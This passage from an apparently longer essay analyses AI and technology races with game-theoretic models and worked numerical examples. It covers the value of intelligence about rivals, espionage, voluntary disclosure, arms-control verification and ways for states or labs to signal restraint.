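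Consider two states that are both at the second level. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing and so expects to lose half of the enmity, e/2. One of them could instead deploy the weaker version. Suppose that a single attempt has a probability w of ending the race, including a small probability δ of ending it in disaster. Deploying early is worthwhile if

e × w > 2δ.

With w at 13 percent and δ at 1 percent, the state deploys early if enmity is above 0.15.

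A state that is still at the first level faces a harder choice, because the weaker version is the best it can build and it doesn't yet understand it well. In the draft's main example, its attempt has an 11 percent chance of disaster, compared with 1 percent for a state at the second level using a version of the same power. It therefore needs a stronger reason to deploy. Under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of progress, Stafford and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on e × w:

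- If e × w is no more than 2δ, both states wait until the technology is safe, and there is no risk.
- If e × w is somewhat higher, a laggard waits, but it would deploy if it caught up. The race is more dangerous when the states are level.
- If e × w is higher still, the laggard deploys a version it barely understands. The race is more dangerous when there is a gap, and it becomes safer if the laggard catches up.

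The last result conflicts with the contest model, where the risk was always highest between equally capable rivals. In that model, a racer can always give up a little safety for a slightly better chance of winning, so equally capable rivals keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the technology has only a few versions, and a racer that catches up can get the same performance with less risk. Their result is more plausible for technologies that become safer as developers learn about them, while the contest model's result is more plausible for races that a small shortcut can decide. Fernández Domingos and Han found that players who were behind made more unsafe moves, which is weak evidence that racers who fall behind take more risks out of desperation.

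The draft assumes that both states always know each other's level, so it doesn't compare public with private information. It shows, however, that the size of a lead is not enough to judge whether the lead is safe. A leader that learns its rival is behind also needs to know how hostile the rival is and whether it already has something worth deploying. A hostile rival that is behind but has a workable, poorly understood technology may be more dangerous than one that is level with the leader.

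Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because states may then use it when they would otherwise have waited. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the laggard waits if deploying its most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 17 percent, and the leader waits too if the risk is above about 20 percent. Below 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely. These figures describe a best case, because they assume the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.

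### Using knowledge of a rival to sustain restraint

When states interact repeatedly, public knowledge lets each side make its restraint depend on what the other does, which isn't possible in a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms observe each other's capabilities continuously. If the danger from outrunning safety research is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are possible. They also show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now.

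That threat works only if a firm would notice that its rival had sped up. Knowing each other's capabilities can therefore help equally capable rivals slow down together in a longer race, even though it tempts them to cut safety in a one-off race.

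## How much information about a rival is worth buying

The models so far fix in advance what each racer knows. In practice, an actor has to decide how much money, staff and time to spend on finding out where its rival stands. The *value of information* is how much better the actor expects to do if it learns something before it decides:

value of information = expected payoff when deciding after the news − expected payoff of the best decision without it

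The actor shouldn't pay more for information about a rival than its value, which is zero if the actor would set the same deployment limit whatever it learned.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An actor, the buyer, thinks its rival is equally likely to be close behind or far behind. The rival's safety level is 0.7 and enmity is 0.9. The buyer can set a cautious limit (safety level 1) or a loose one (0.6). The payoffs follow the same formula as before.

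| Buyer's limit | Rival | Buyer's chance of winning | Buyer's payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Far | 95% | 0.954 | 1.5% |
| Cautious | Close | 40% | 0.442 | 18% |
| Loose | Far | 99% | 0.595 | 40% |
| Loose | Close | 80% | 0.494 | 38% |

With no information about its rival, the buyer expects 0.698 from the cautious limit and 0.544 from the loose one, so it chooses the cautious limit. If it could first learn where the rival stands, it would keep the cautious limit against a far rival and switch to the loose one against a close rival, and would expect 0.724. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.026, or 2.6 percent of the difference in value between a safe win and a disaster. If that difference were 100 billion dollars, the buyer should pay at most 2.6 billion to know its rival's position for certain.

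The information also raises the disaster risk from about 10 percent to about 20 percent, because the buyer now takes a large risk whenever the rival is close. The rival's expected payoff falls by 0.136 on average, about five times what the buyer gains. So the information has a positive private value for the buyer but a negative social value, even without counting people outside the race.

The buyer is acting sensibly by its own standards, but it uses the information to take a risk that other people share. Being less cautious against a close rival gains it 0.052 of the prize and adds 20 percentage points of disaster risk. If the buyer also cared about outsiders, and valued their loss in a disaster at more than 0.26 of the prize, it would stay cautious whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing to it and would not harm anyone else.

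The social value can also be positive, depending on what the buyer would have done without the news. The next table varies the buyer's initial belief.

| Initial belief that the rival is close | Limit without the news | Value of perfect information | Disaster risk without it | Disaster risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cautious | 0.005 | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | Cautious | 0.026 | 10% | 20% |
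| 85% | Cautious | 0.044 | 16% | 33% |
| 90% | Loose | 0.036 | 38% | 34% |
| 95% | Loose | 0.018 | 38% | 36% |

The buyer switches from its cautious limit to its loose one when it is about 87 percent sure that the rival is close. Information is worth most to the buyer near that point, because that is where it is least sure which limit to choose. Below 87 percent, news about the rival can only lead the buyer to take more risk. Above that, the buyer is already racing out of fear, so news can only lead it to take less risk, which also benefits the rival and outsiders.

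### Why a rough estimate can be worth nothing

Real sources make mistakes. Suppose a report says either "close" or "far" and is equally accurate in both cases. Loosening gains the buyer 0.052 if the rival really is close but costs it 0.359 if the rival is far, so it should loosen only if the odds of a close rival are better than about 7 to 1. An 80 percent accurate report that says "close" moves the buyer from 50 to 80 percent sure, and it stays cautious. Since the report can't change the limit, it is worth exactly zero. Once accuracy exceeds 87 percent, the value is

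½ × (accuracy × 0.052 − (1 − accuracy) × 0.359)

| Accuracy of the report | Value to the buyer | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.005 | 21% |
| 95% | 0.016 | 20% |
| 98% | 0.022 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.026 | 20% |

A report that is 90 percent accurate gives the buyer only a fifth of the benefit of perfect information. It also raises the risk of disaster slightly more than perfect information does, because the buyer sometimes relaxes its safety precautions when the rival is actually far behind. Everyone else fares worst when reports are just accurate enough for the buyer to act on.

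The accuracy the buyer needs depends on what it already believes. If it is 80 percent sure that the rival is close, a report that is 64 percent accurate can raise its confidence above the threshold. If it is only 20 percent sure, it needs a report that is about 97 percent accurate.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information may add nothing to a decision maker's payoff. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) draws out the implication. Free information never hurts a lone decision maker, so if a little is worthless and a lot is useful, each extra amount must, over some range, be worth more than the one before. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why this happens when there are only a few options. Each option is the best one across a whole range of beliefs,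 and news that leaves the decision maker inside the same range is worth nothing. A buyer that could adjust its choice by any amount would react a little to a weak report but gain very little, because its original choice was already close to the best one.

Spreading a budget thinly can therefore waste all of it. A single report that is 80 percent accurate is worthless to the buyer. But if two such reports are independent and both are "close", the buyer is 94 percent sure and should loosen, so the pair is worth 0.009. Independence matters because two analysts who rely on the same leaked test results are not much better than one.

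Radner and Stiglitz noted that their result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer proves that even the smallest amount has some value if the decision maker can choose its form. In the example, the buyer could pay for a source that has a 10 percent chance of finding conclusive proof when the rival is close and otherwise finds nothing. That source is worth 0.0026. Measured by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, it provides less than a fifth as much information as the 80 percent accurate report, which is worth nothing.

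A small budget may therefore be better spent on a small chance of proof than on a general impression. However, the proof must produce almost no false alarms. If a far rival set it off 1.5 percent of the time, the buyer would be only 87 percent sure that the rival was close after seeing it, and the source would be worthless again.

### When the rival knows that the buyer is looking

A lone decision maker can always ignore what it learns, so more information can't lower its expected payoff. This isn't guaranteed in a game. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that all the players react when one player's information changes, so a player may prefer a less accurate source.

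The worked example shows how this can happen if a close rival also has a choice. Suppose the rival can stay at safety level 0.7 or switch to a riskier version at 0.5. The example's chances of winning imply a decisiveness of about 4.5. At that level, the rival's switch lowers a cautious buyer's chance of winning from 40 to 21 percent, and a loose buyer's from 80 to 62 percent. The rival knows its own position and chooses at the same time as the buyer.

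The rival does better by staying at 0.7 if it expects the buyer to be cautious (0.46 instead of 0.41), and by switching to 0.5 if it expects the buyer to be loose (0.23 instead of 0.19). What it expects depends on what it thinks the buyer knows, because an uninformed buyer will be cautious, while an informed one will be loose when the rival is close.

| What happens | Close rival's safety level | Buyer's payoff | Disaster risk |
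|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't look, and the rival knows this | 0.7 | 0.698 | 10% |
| Buyer looks secretly | 0.7 | 0.724 | 20% |
| Buyer looks, and the rival knows this | 0.5 | 0.672 | 23% |
| Buyer doesn't look, but the rival thinks it has | 0.5 | 0.603 | 20% |

Perfect information is worth 0.026 if the buyer gets it secretly, but −0.025 if the rival finds out. In the second case, the buyer still loosens its limit against a close rival, because caution would now be even worse, but it ends up with less than if neither side had expected it to look.

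Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that it is misleading to call this a negative value of information, because the comparison is between two different games, one in which the rival thinks the buyer is uninformed and one in which it knows the buyer is informed. He shows that if both possibilities are put into one larger game, and only the buyer's own information improves, the buyer can't be worse off. The table is consistent with this result. Looking always raises the buyer's payoff when the rival's belief stays the same, from 0.698 to 0.724 or from 0.603 to 0.672, so the harm to the buyer comes from the change in the rival's belief.

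Secrecy gives the buyer limited protection, because a rival can work out that the information is worth buying without detecting the purchase. In the example, a close rival switches to the riskier version once it thinks there is more than a 54 percent chance that the buyer knows its capability. If secret information costs less than 0.026, the buyer will want it whatever the rival believes. The rival can predict this and switches, which leaves the buyer with 0.672 minus the price. The buyer would do better if it could prove that it hadn't bought the information.

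At prices between 0.026 and 0.069, the rival's expectations can be self-fulfilling. The buyer has no reason to pay if the rival assumes the buyer won't look, but if the rival assumes the buyer will look, looking is worth 0.069 and the buyer pays.

Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, find a similar reaction in a model where a rival steals know-how rather than measuring capability. The target can't detect an infiltration, but it correctly judges how likely one is. When the likelihood is high, it gives up on its research sooner, which leaves the thief less to steal.

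An actor may also reveal what it knows by acting on it. In a model of secret intelligence by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy who acts boldly on a secret is found out, while one who holds back makes the target less suspicious and more likely to communicate truthfully, which makes a later bold move more tempting. The informed player in *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) likewise pretends to be weak so that its opponent keeps playing. A developer that loosened its limits just after a rival's unannounced breakthrough would risk exposing its source, so the 0.026 in the example may be available only once.

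### When being watched makes a rival safer

In the example, alerting a rival is harmful because a close rival responds by taking more risk. If the rival instead responded by giving up something dangerous, open information would be worth more than secret information.

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a case like this. One state secretly decides whether to build a bomb. Another, which wants to prevent it, gets an intelligence report and decides whether to attack. Both know how accurate the reports are. A state that hasn't built a bomb can prove this by opening its facilities, but some states find inspection so damaging or humiliating that they would rather be attacked.

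In the article's main example, the reports are 80 percent accurate and the chance of an attack is 73 percent. The watcher attacks a state that refuses inspection 37.5 percent of the time even when the state has built nothing and the report is correct, because it reasons that a state facing such weak intelligence would probably have built a bomb. If accuracy rises to 95 percent and the payoffs stay the same, the article's formulas give about a 9 percent chance of an attack. The chance that the state builds a bomb falls from 74 to 6 percent, because it expects the watcher to find out.

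Jelnov and colleagues find that neither side's expected payoff ever falls as accuracy improves, and suggest that the suspected state might even want to help pay for its enemy's intelligence. But in the same example, a modest improvement in accuracy, from 60 to 80 percent, makes a state that refuses inspection more likely to build, raising the probability from 63 to 82 percent. The watcher attacks less often after a report that finds nothing, so a state that builds undetected is safer.

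In the bomb model, the watcher can destroy what it finds, so the other state has a strong reason not to build. A developer in a technology race who discovers a close rival can usually only speed up. Open monitoring is more likely to make a race safer if the watcher can respond in some way other than racing, such as by threatening to end a shared slowdown.

Shared interests can also make openness harmless. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) describes a class of games in which more information benefits every player because the same outcome is best for all of them. Racers with very low enmity are close to sharing a best outcome in this way.

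### Buying a look at a rival's plans

Most economic models of espionage concern a rival's plans. Measuring its capability is a different problem, because a rival can change its plans as soon as it suspects a spy but can't quickly change how advanced its technology is.

In Solan and Yariv's *Games with espionage* (2004), two players choose their strategies before play starts, and one of them can buy a noisy signal of the other's choice. When each player has two options, the price usually affects whether the spy buys a signal but not how accurate a signal it buys. This is probably because the spy has something to learn only if its target is unpredictable, and the target stays unpredictable only if it gains equally from both options. Only one level of accuracy makes those gains equal, and that level depends on the target's payoffs, not on the price. Solan and Yariv also find that the spy acts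 on the signal as if it were certain to be correct.

The model also applies to an established firm that wants to deter a newcomer. The newcomer spies if and only if the established firm would benefit from publicly committing to a plan. The established firm might therefore benefit from being spied on, because spying makes its threat to fight visible and so believable.

Matsui (1989), in *Information leakage forces cooperation*, studies leaks that nobody pays for. Two players interact repeatedly, and there is a small chance that, before they begin, one learns the other's whole strategy and can revise its own. If that chance is small enough, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A racer that planned to hold back for as long as its rival did would benefit if that plan leaked. The result doesn't carry over to leaks about capability,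 which show what a rival could do but not whether it is willing to hold back.

A target that knows about the spying can also try to distort what the spy sees. Chen and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Barrachina and others in which an established firm does this to a rival deciding whether to enter its market, and can benefit from being spied on.

Crooked Timber's *Gentlemen don't read other gentlemen's mail, yet again* (2023) goes further and argues that spies are useless, even when they are right, if the other side can plant false information most of the time. This is too strong for the worked example, where both a close and a far rival do better if the buyer is cautious. A rival that controlled the source would therefore always make it report "far". If a close rival managed this half the time, an otherwise perfect source would be worth 0.013 instead of 0.026. The buyer could still trust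 a report of "close", because no rival would want to fake one. The argument works when the rival benefits from faking the report that the buyer would act on.

### When both sides can buy

Buying information can become a race of its own. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, use a game in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they both find it. With no information, each expects half the treasure. A player that alone knows the location expects three-quarters, but if both know it, each expects half again.

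Now suppose each player can buy the treasure's location. Buying is worth a quarter of the treasure to each player whether or not the other buys, so both buy at any price below that. Each then gets half the treasure, as before, minus the price. Two developers that each spend heavily on tracking the other could end up in the same position, gaining no advantage but unable to stop without falling behind.

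*Information acquisition in conflicts* (Morath and Münster, 2013) studies this kind of overspending in an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins and everyone pays what they bid. This resembles a race in which the best performer always wins and nobody recovers what they spent. Before bidding, a contestant can pay to learn how much it values the prize. If opponents can see that it bought this information but not what it learned, contestants buy at prices too high to be worthwhile overall. They don't overspend in this way if the purchase is secret, or if opponents can also see the findings.

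The case in which contestants buy too much information is common in practice, because companies and states often know that a rival has an intelligence programme without knowing what it has found. But the contestants in this model learn about themselves rather than each other, and their contest carries no risk of disaster. The model therefore supports the general worry about overspending more than any particular budget.

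### Setting a budget

An actor can start by working out how sure it would have to be of its rival's position to change its limit. If its current belief is far from that threshold, only a very accurate and surprising report could change the limit, and the budget should be small. In the example, a buyer that is 10 percent sure its rival is close would gain 0.005 from perfect information, while a buyer that is 85 percent sure would gain 0.044. An actor that can't name any finding that would change its limit has no reason to buy information for setting it, though it may want the same information for other decisions, such as hiring or security.

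The buyer should next consider how accurate the source will be on the day the buyer sets its limit, since an older report may be out of date by then. Overconfidence in a source can make useful information harmful. If the buyer thinks a source is 95 percent accurate when it is really 85 percent accurate, the buyer expects to gain 0.016 but loses 0.005 by trusting the report. A buyer that can't test a source's accuracy should probably treat a source near the threshold as worthless.

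Buying information has drawbacks besides its price. If waiting for a report delays the buyer's decision and lowers its chance of winning by four percentage points, the buyer loses more than even perfect information is worth. Gathering the information can also anger or alarm the rival, and in the example that harm outweighs the benefit.

Outside experts who sell information may have interests that differ from the buyer's. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (Milchtaich, 2026) shows that a seller can sometimes earn more by first releasing some information for free, and that the buyer is always worse off when this happens. This can happen to a buyer in a contest with others, but not to one facing a simple decision. For instance, a free public estimate that two rivals are nearly level could make both willing to pay for a more exact one.

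Finally, a government or a responsible developer should subtract the harm to others. In the example with secret information, the result is

0.026 − 0.10 × outsiders' loss from a disaster

where the loss is a fraction or multiple of the prize. If outsiders would lose as much as the prize is worth, the total is −0.074, and that still leaves out the rival's losses. An actor that would otherwise be cautious should then spend nothing on information whose only use is to tell it when to take more risk. The case for spending, including public money, is strongest when an actor is about to cut safety because it fears a rival that may in fact be far behind.

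## When rivals reveal, hide or exaggerate what they can do

An actor can sometimes learn how capable a rival is without spying on it. The rival may publish its results, demonstrate its technology or boast about it, and even its silence can be informative. How much the actor should believe a rival's claim depends on whether anyone can check it and on what the rival gains if others accept it.

### Why silence can give a rival away

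Suppose a laboratory may be weak, middling or strong, and its customers think each is equally likely. If they knew which it was, they would pay 1, 2 or 6 respectively for its services. If every laboratory stays silent, customers pay the average, 3. A strong laboratory can get 6 by publishing test results that customers can check, so it publishes. Customers then know that a silent laboratory is weak or middling and pay it only 1.5, so a middling laboratory publishes too and gets 2. Now only weak laboratories are silent, and customers pay them 1. Customers therefore learn how capable each laboratory is, even though disclosure is voluntary.

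Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. The argument holds if buyers can check what sellers disclose, disclosure is free, every seller can disclose, and every seller wants to look as good as possible. Any of these conditions can fail in a technology race.

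### What stops the unravelling

If customers can't check claims, a weak laboratory will claim to be strong. Sensible customers then ignore all such claims and keep paying the same price. A bluff can still succeed against someone who believes it, and Nikita Khrushchev tried one in the late 1950s with his claims about Soviet missiles.

Kydd (2000), in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, models a dispute between two states, one of which may be rich or poor and is the only one that knows which. If it is poor, it can't afford the weapons to back up a demand for a better settlement, but it can bluff by making the demand anyway. A trusting opponent gives in, while a sceptical one refuses and both states arm. The first state's spending then shows whether it is rich, and the two settle without fighting. Arms races can therefore make war less likely by reducing uncertainty. This is less reassuring when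 the technology is itself dangerous to develop, because a racer that proves its strength by building more of the technology adds to the shared risk.

Even an honest disclosure can leak know-how. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked test results could steer competitors towards research they hadn't thought promising. Suppose a laboratory in the example loses 1.5 this way when it publishes. A strong laboratory still publishes and keeps 4.5, but a middling one would keep only 0.5, so it stays silent and customers can no longer tell it from a weak one. If the loss is 5 instead, even strong laboratories stay silent.

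Silence may also have an innocent explanation. A laboratory may not have finished its tests, or it may have promised a partner confidentiality. Suppose publishing is free again, but some laboratories can't publish, whatever their capability, and customers don't know which ones. Once more than a quarter of laboratories can't publish, a middling one that can publish earns more by staying silent. If half can't, customers pay a silent laboratory 2.4, while a middling one would get only 2 by publishing.

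These obstacles don't explain all secrecy. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) observes that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to prove their capabilities credibly and with little effort. He argues that strong and weak states may both prefer concealment even when proof would take no effort at all.

One reason to hide capability in a race is that looking strong can be a disadvantage. In the earlier example with no luck and enmity at 0.9, a state with capability 1.2 cut its safety level from 0.63 to 0.11 when it learned that its rival's capability was 1.1. If the rival kept its capability hidden, it could win by releasing at a safety level just under 0.53, with an expected payoff of about 0.53. If it revealed its capability, it would lose and expect only 0.01.

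A rival with capability 0.3 is in the opposite position. It can't win either way, but if it reveals its weakness, the stronger state can be completely safe and still win. The weak rival's expected payoff then rises from 0.06 to 0.10, because a safe defeat is better for it than a disaster. Unravelling could therefore start with the weakest racer, and a leader should suspect that a silent rival is close in capability.

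Weakness is harder to prove than strength, because a laboratory can demonstrate a powerful system but can't easily show that it has no better one in reserve. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that ruling out secret AI systems might require tracking large amounts of a country's computing power, which is far more intrusive than testing the systems it admits to having.

### Reasons to show strength

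A leader may reveal what it can do in order to persuade laggards to give up. Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir examine this in *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), where contestants don't know whether the innovation they are pursuing is possible. News of a competitor's progress discourages those who are behind, since they are now less likely to win. But it also gives them a reason to keep trying, because the innovation is now more likely to be possible. The organizer therefore has to time such news carefully. A leader that shows off a breakthrough early, while others still doubt that the approach works, may attract competition.

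Customers, investors and allies are a better audience for a display of strength because they usually want to back the strongest side. Their interests are close to those of the buyers in the unravelling argument. But a laboratory can't always show its results to customers without its rivals seeing them too.

States also reveal military capabilities to deter attack, although some weapons work only while they are secret. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes the trade-off. An adversary that learns of a secret capability may find a countermeasure, but an adversary that doesn't know about it won't be deterred by it. The paper finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it.

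Revealing a capability can also push a rival into poor investments. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies how the United States revealed new weapons, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. A related article in War on the Rocks says that unveiling these aircraft was part of a successful approach to competing with the Soviet Union, and argues that such disclosures can make an adversary doubt its own forces and waste resources. Military planners may want that result, but it doesn't make a race safer if the rival responds by hurrying.

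Openness can help a state that is not building up its strength. In Monteiro and Debs's *Known Unknowns*, a state decides whether to make a military investment that would greatly shift the balance of power. If others can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to arm before others find out. Others know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. An innocent state then suffers because others can't see what it is doing, as in the bomb-builder model in the previous section.

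### Reasons to hide it

A racer may want to protect its bargaining position. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep the discovery secret.

Suppose that, on average, the old technology takes four years to produce the product, while finding the new technology takes two years and using it takes one more. Each firm spends 1 million dollars a year. If firm A has the new technology and firm B doesn't know, B may keep looking for it, with about a 17 percent chance of winning. If A reveals its discovery, B knows it has little time left and does better by using the old technology, which gives it a 20 percent chance. This improves B's alternative to buying a licence, so A has to charge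 less for one.

| Prize for the winner | A's expected profit from patenting and licensing | A's expected profit from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7.8 million | 7.5 million |
| 40 million | 31.8 million | 32.5 million |

Licensing ends the race sooner and saves the two firms about 0.67 million between them, whatever the size of the prize. But the extra 3 percentage points in B's chance of winning are worth more when the prize is larger. In this example, secrecy becomes more profitable for A once the prize is above 19 million.

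The numbers apply when B hasn't found the technology and keeps looking for it as long as A says nothing. They also depend on strong "prior-use" protection, a legal right to go on using a technology that someone else has since patented, so that B can't shut A out by finding it later. In Kim and Poggi's full model, firms conceal breakthroughs when the prize is large enough and this protection is strong enough, and disclose them when protection is weak. The result suggests that raising the stakes of a race can make the racers more secretive. Firms in the model face no shared disaster, however, so it treats slower innovation purely as a loss.

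A strong actor may also want to look weak to keep the advantage of surprise. China sent troops into North Korea secretly in 1950. This gave it a large tactical advantage over the United Nations forces, but an open deployment might have persuaded them to halt without a fight. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models this dilemma. A state in a crisis wants its opponent to think it is strong, so that it gets a better deal, but if war comes it would rather the opponent had thought it weak. Slantchev shows that a strong actor may pretend to be weak even while still bargaining. For a developer, the equivalent would be to hold back a system so that rivals don't speed up before its release.

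Some uncertainty comes from strategy alone. In the models in Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), two states start with no secrets, decide how much to invest in their forces and then bargain. If a state always armed heavily, its rival would come to offer it good terms, and the state could then save money by arming lightly. But if the rival expected that, it would offer worse terms, and heavy arming would become worthwhile again. States therefore have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Asking them to be more open won't change this unless it also changes what each side gains from being unpredictable.

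### Proving a point without exposing too much

When racers want to prove something, such as that they are keeping an agreement, the proof can put them at risk. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may help an enemy attack or outcompete it. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

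Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating on an agreement undetected and loses 5 if inspectors catch it. To deter cheating, inspectors must catch more than 37.5 percent of violations. The agreement is worth 4 to an honest state, but inspection also exposes its secrets. If inspection thorough enough to catch every violation would do 8 of harm, and less thorough inspection proportionally less, then catching 40 percent does 3.2 of harm and the honest state accepts. If full inspection would do 12 of harm, catching 40 percent does 4.8, and any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating does more harm than the agreement is worth.

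Better inspection methods can make agreement possible by providing the same assurance while revealing less. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. The country being overflown can inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. The paper also describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

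Bucknall and colleagues think research into AI verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. Joint work on testing whether AI systems can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is riskier, because the tests may contain sensitive knowledge.

Thurnherr applies similar reasoning to the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced systems, and asks what they should share with institutes elsewhere. She would judge each kind of information by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak would advance capabilities or threaten security. This produces three groups:

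- **Share by default:** standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, and lessons about running an institute.
- **Decide case by case:** early safety research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed testing methods, and test results for systems that companies have already released.
- **Hold back from the network:** test results from before a system's release, access to unreleased systems, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and secrets such as model weights.

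Test results for unreleased systems are probably the most useful information for a government that wants to know how advanced other countries' developers are, but Thurnherr would not share them by default. The information she would share freely helps institutes measure capability in the same way, but doesn't show how capable any developer is. She allows that pairs of trusted allies could exchange some of the most sensitive information. The institutes also have reason to be careful because they depend on companies' goodwill. A company may stop sharing its results if it expects them to spread, unless the law requires it to share them.

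Intermediaries can reveal a conclusion without revealing the evidence. An institute could confirm that a system is below some level of capability while keeping the test secret, and evaluators placed inside AI companies could do the same. Others would have to trust the intermediary's competence and independence, and a close rival learns something about the gap between them even from a one-word answer.

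### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also offer a laggard some of its technology if the laggard agrees to stay out of the most dangerous part of the race. This goes beyond disclosure because it makes the laggard more capable as well as better informed. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under a treaty in which they agree not to seek nuclear weapons.

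In this preliminary model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits and could lead to a transformative form of AI. Nobody knows how many discoveries that will take. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

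Money wouldn't work as well as sharing technology. A laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

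Whether the two sides agree depends on the size of the gap. If the immediate benefits of research are small, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without being offered anything. If the benefits are larger, the laggard would rather do research than get nothing, however far behind it is. The leader then shares only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its victory, and the laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind to doubt that it will win. In one of the model's examples, the laggard refuses a deal when the gap is one discovery and the leader won't share when it is three or more, so they agree only when the gap is two. If the immediate benefits are very large, they don't agree at any gap.

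The bargain can hold even if monitoring of compliance is imperfect, but the model assumes that both sides know the gap at the start. If they didn't, each might have a reason to exaggerate. In the example, a laggard three discoveries behind would like the leader to think it is only two behind, so that the leader offers a deal. A leader one discovery ahead would like the laggard to think it is two ahead, so that the laggard accepts. Both sides would therefore need a trustworthy way to measure the gap before negotiating, which raises the problem of exposure again.

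The nuclear comparison is encouraging but inexact. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. But military alliances also helped to limit the number, and critics worry that civilian assistance has spread weapons technology. In AI, it may be even harder to separate knowledge that is safe to share from knowledge that helps a lagging rival catch up in the forbidden area.

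### Showing restraint

Rivals sometimes fear an actor's intentions more than its capabilities. Patell and Guest consider a case in which other countries fear that the United States will use powerful AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over every rival, and then threaten their survival. Those countries might attack first to prevent this. The United States could try to reassure them by showing that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them. Proving its capability would not reassure them and could increase their fear.

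Promises are easy to make, so a state usually has to give something up to send a credible signal, and what it gives up matters. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 5 to a restrained state and 15 to an aggressive one, which would gain an extra 10 by crushing its rivals. Spending money up front can't distinguish them, because the aggressive state will match anything the restrained state is willing to spend. A commitment to spend money later regardless of what happens has the same weakness.

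A penalty that depends on the state's later behaviour is more promising. If the state hands over a deposit of 12 and loses it only if it attacks, even an aggressive state does better by holding back. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A public promise works similarly when breaking it would damage a country's reputation, though a state that dominated the world might care little about its reputation.

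They identify two problems that powerful AI makes worse. One is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. If the gain from crushing rivals rose from 10 to 100, a deposit of 12 would no longer deter an attack. The other is that intentions change. A government may be sincere when it promises restraint, but its successors may not share that intention, and power may change the views of the people who hold it.

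A more ambitious approach would be to make the feared action impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help with an attack. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably. Other countries would also have to confirm that the known systems have these limits and that there are no secret systems without them.

Signals of restraint can also reveal capability by accident. Stricter oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes might reassure other countries, but Patell and Guest warn that it could also suggest that new AI-derived weapons are on the way. They think restraint is easier to demonstrate when adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States is on course to get one. A state that advertises its lead to discourage competitors that are behind or to impress allies reduces that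 uncertainty, so it must do more to convince rivals that it would not use the lead against them.

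## How quickly knowledge of a rival goes out of date

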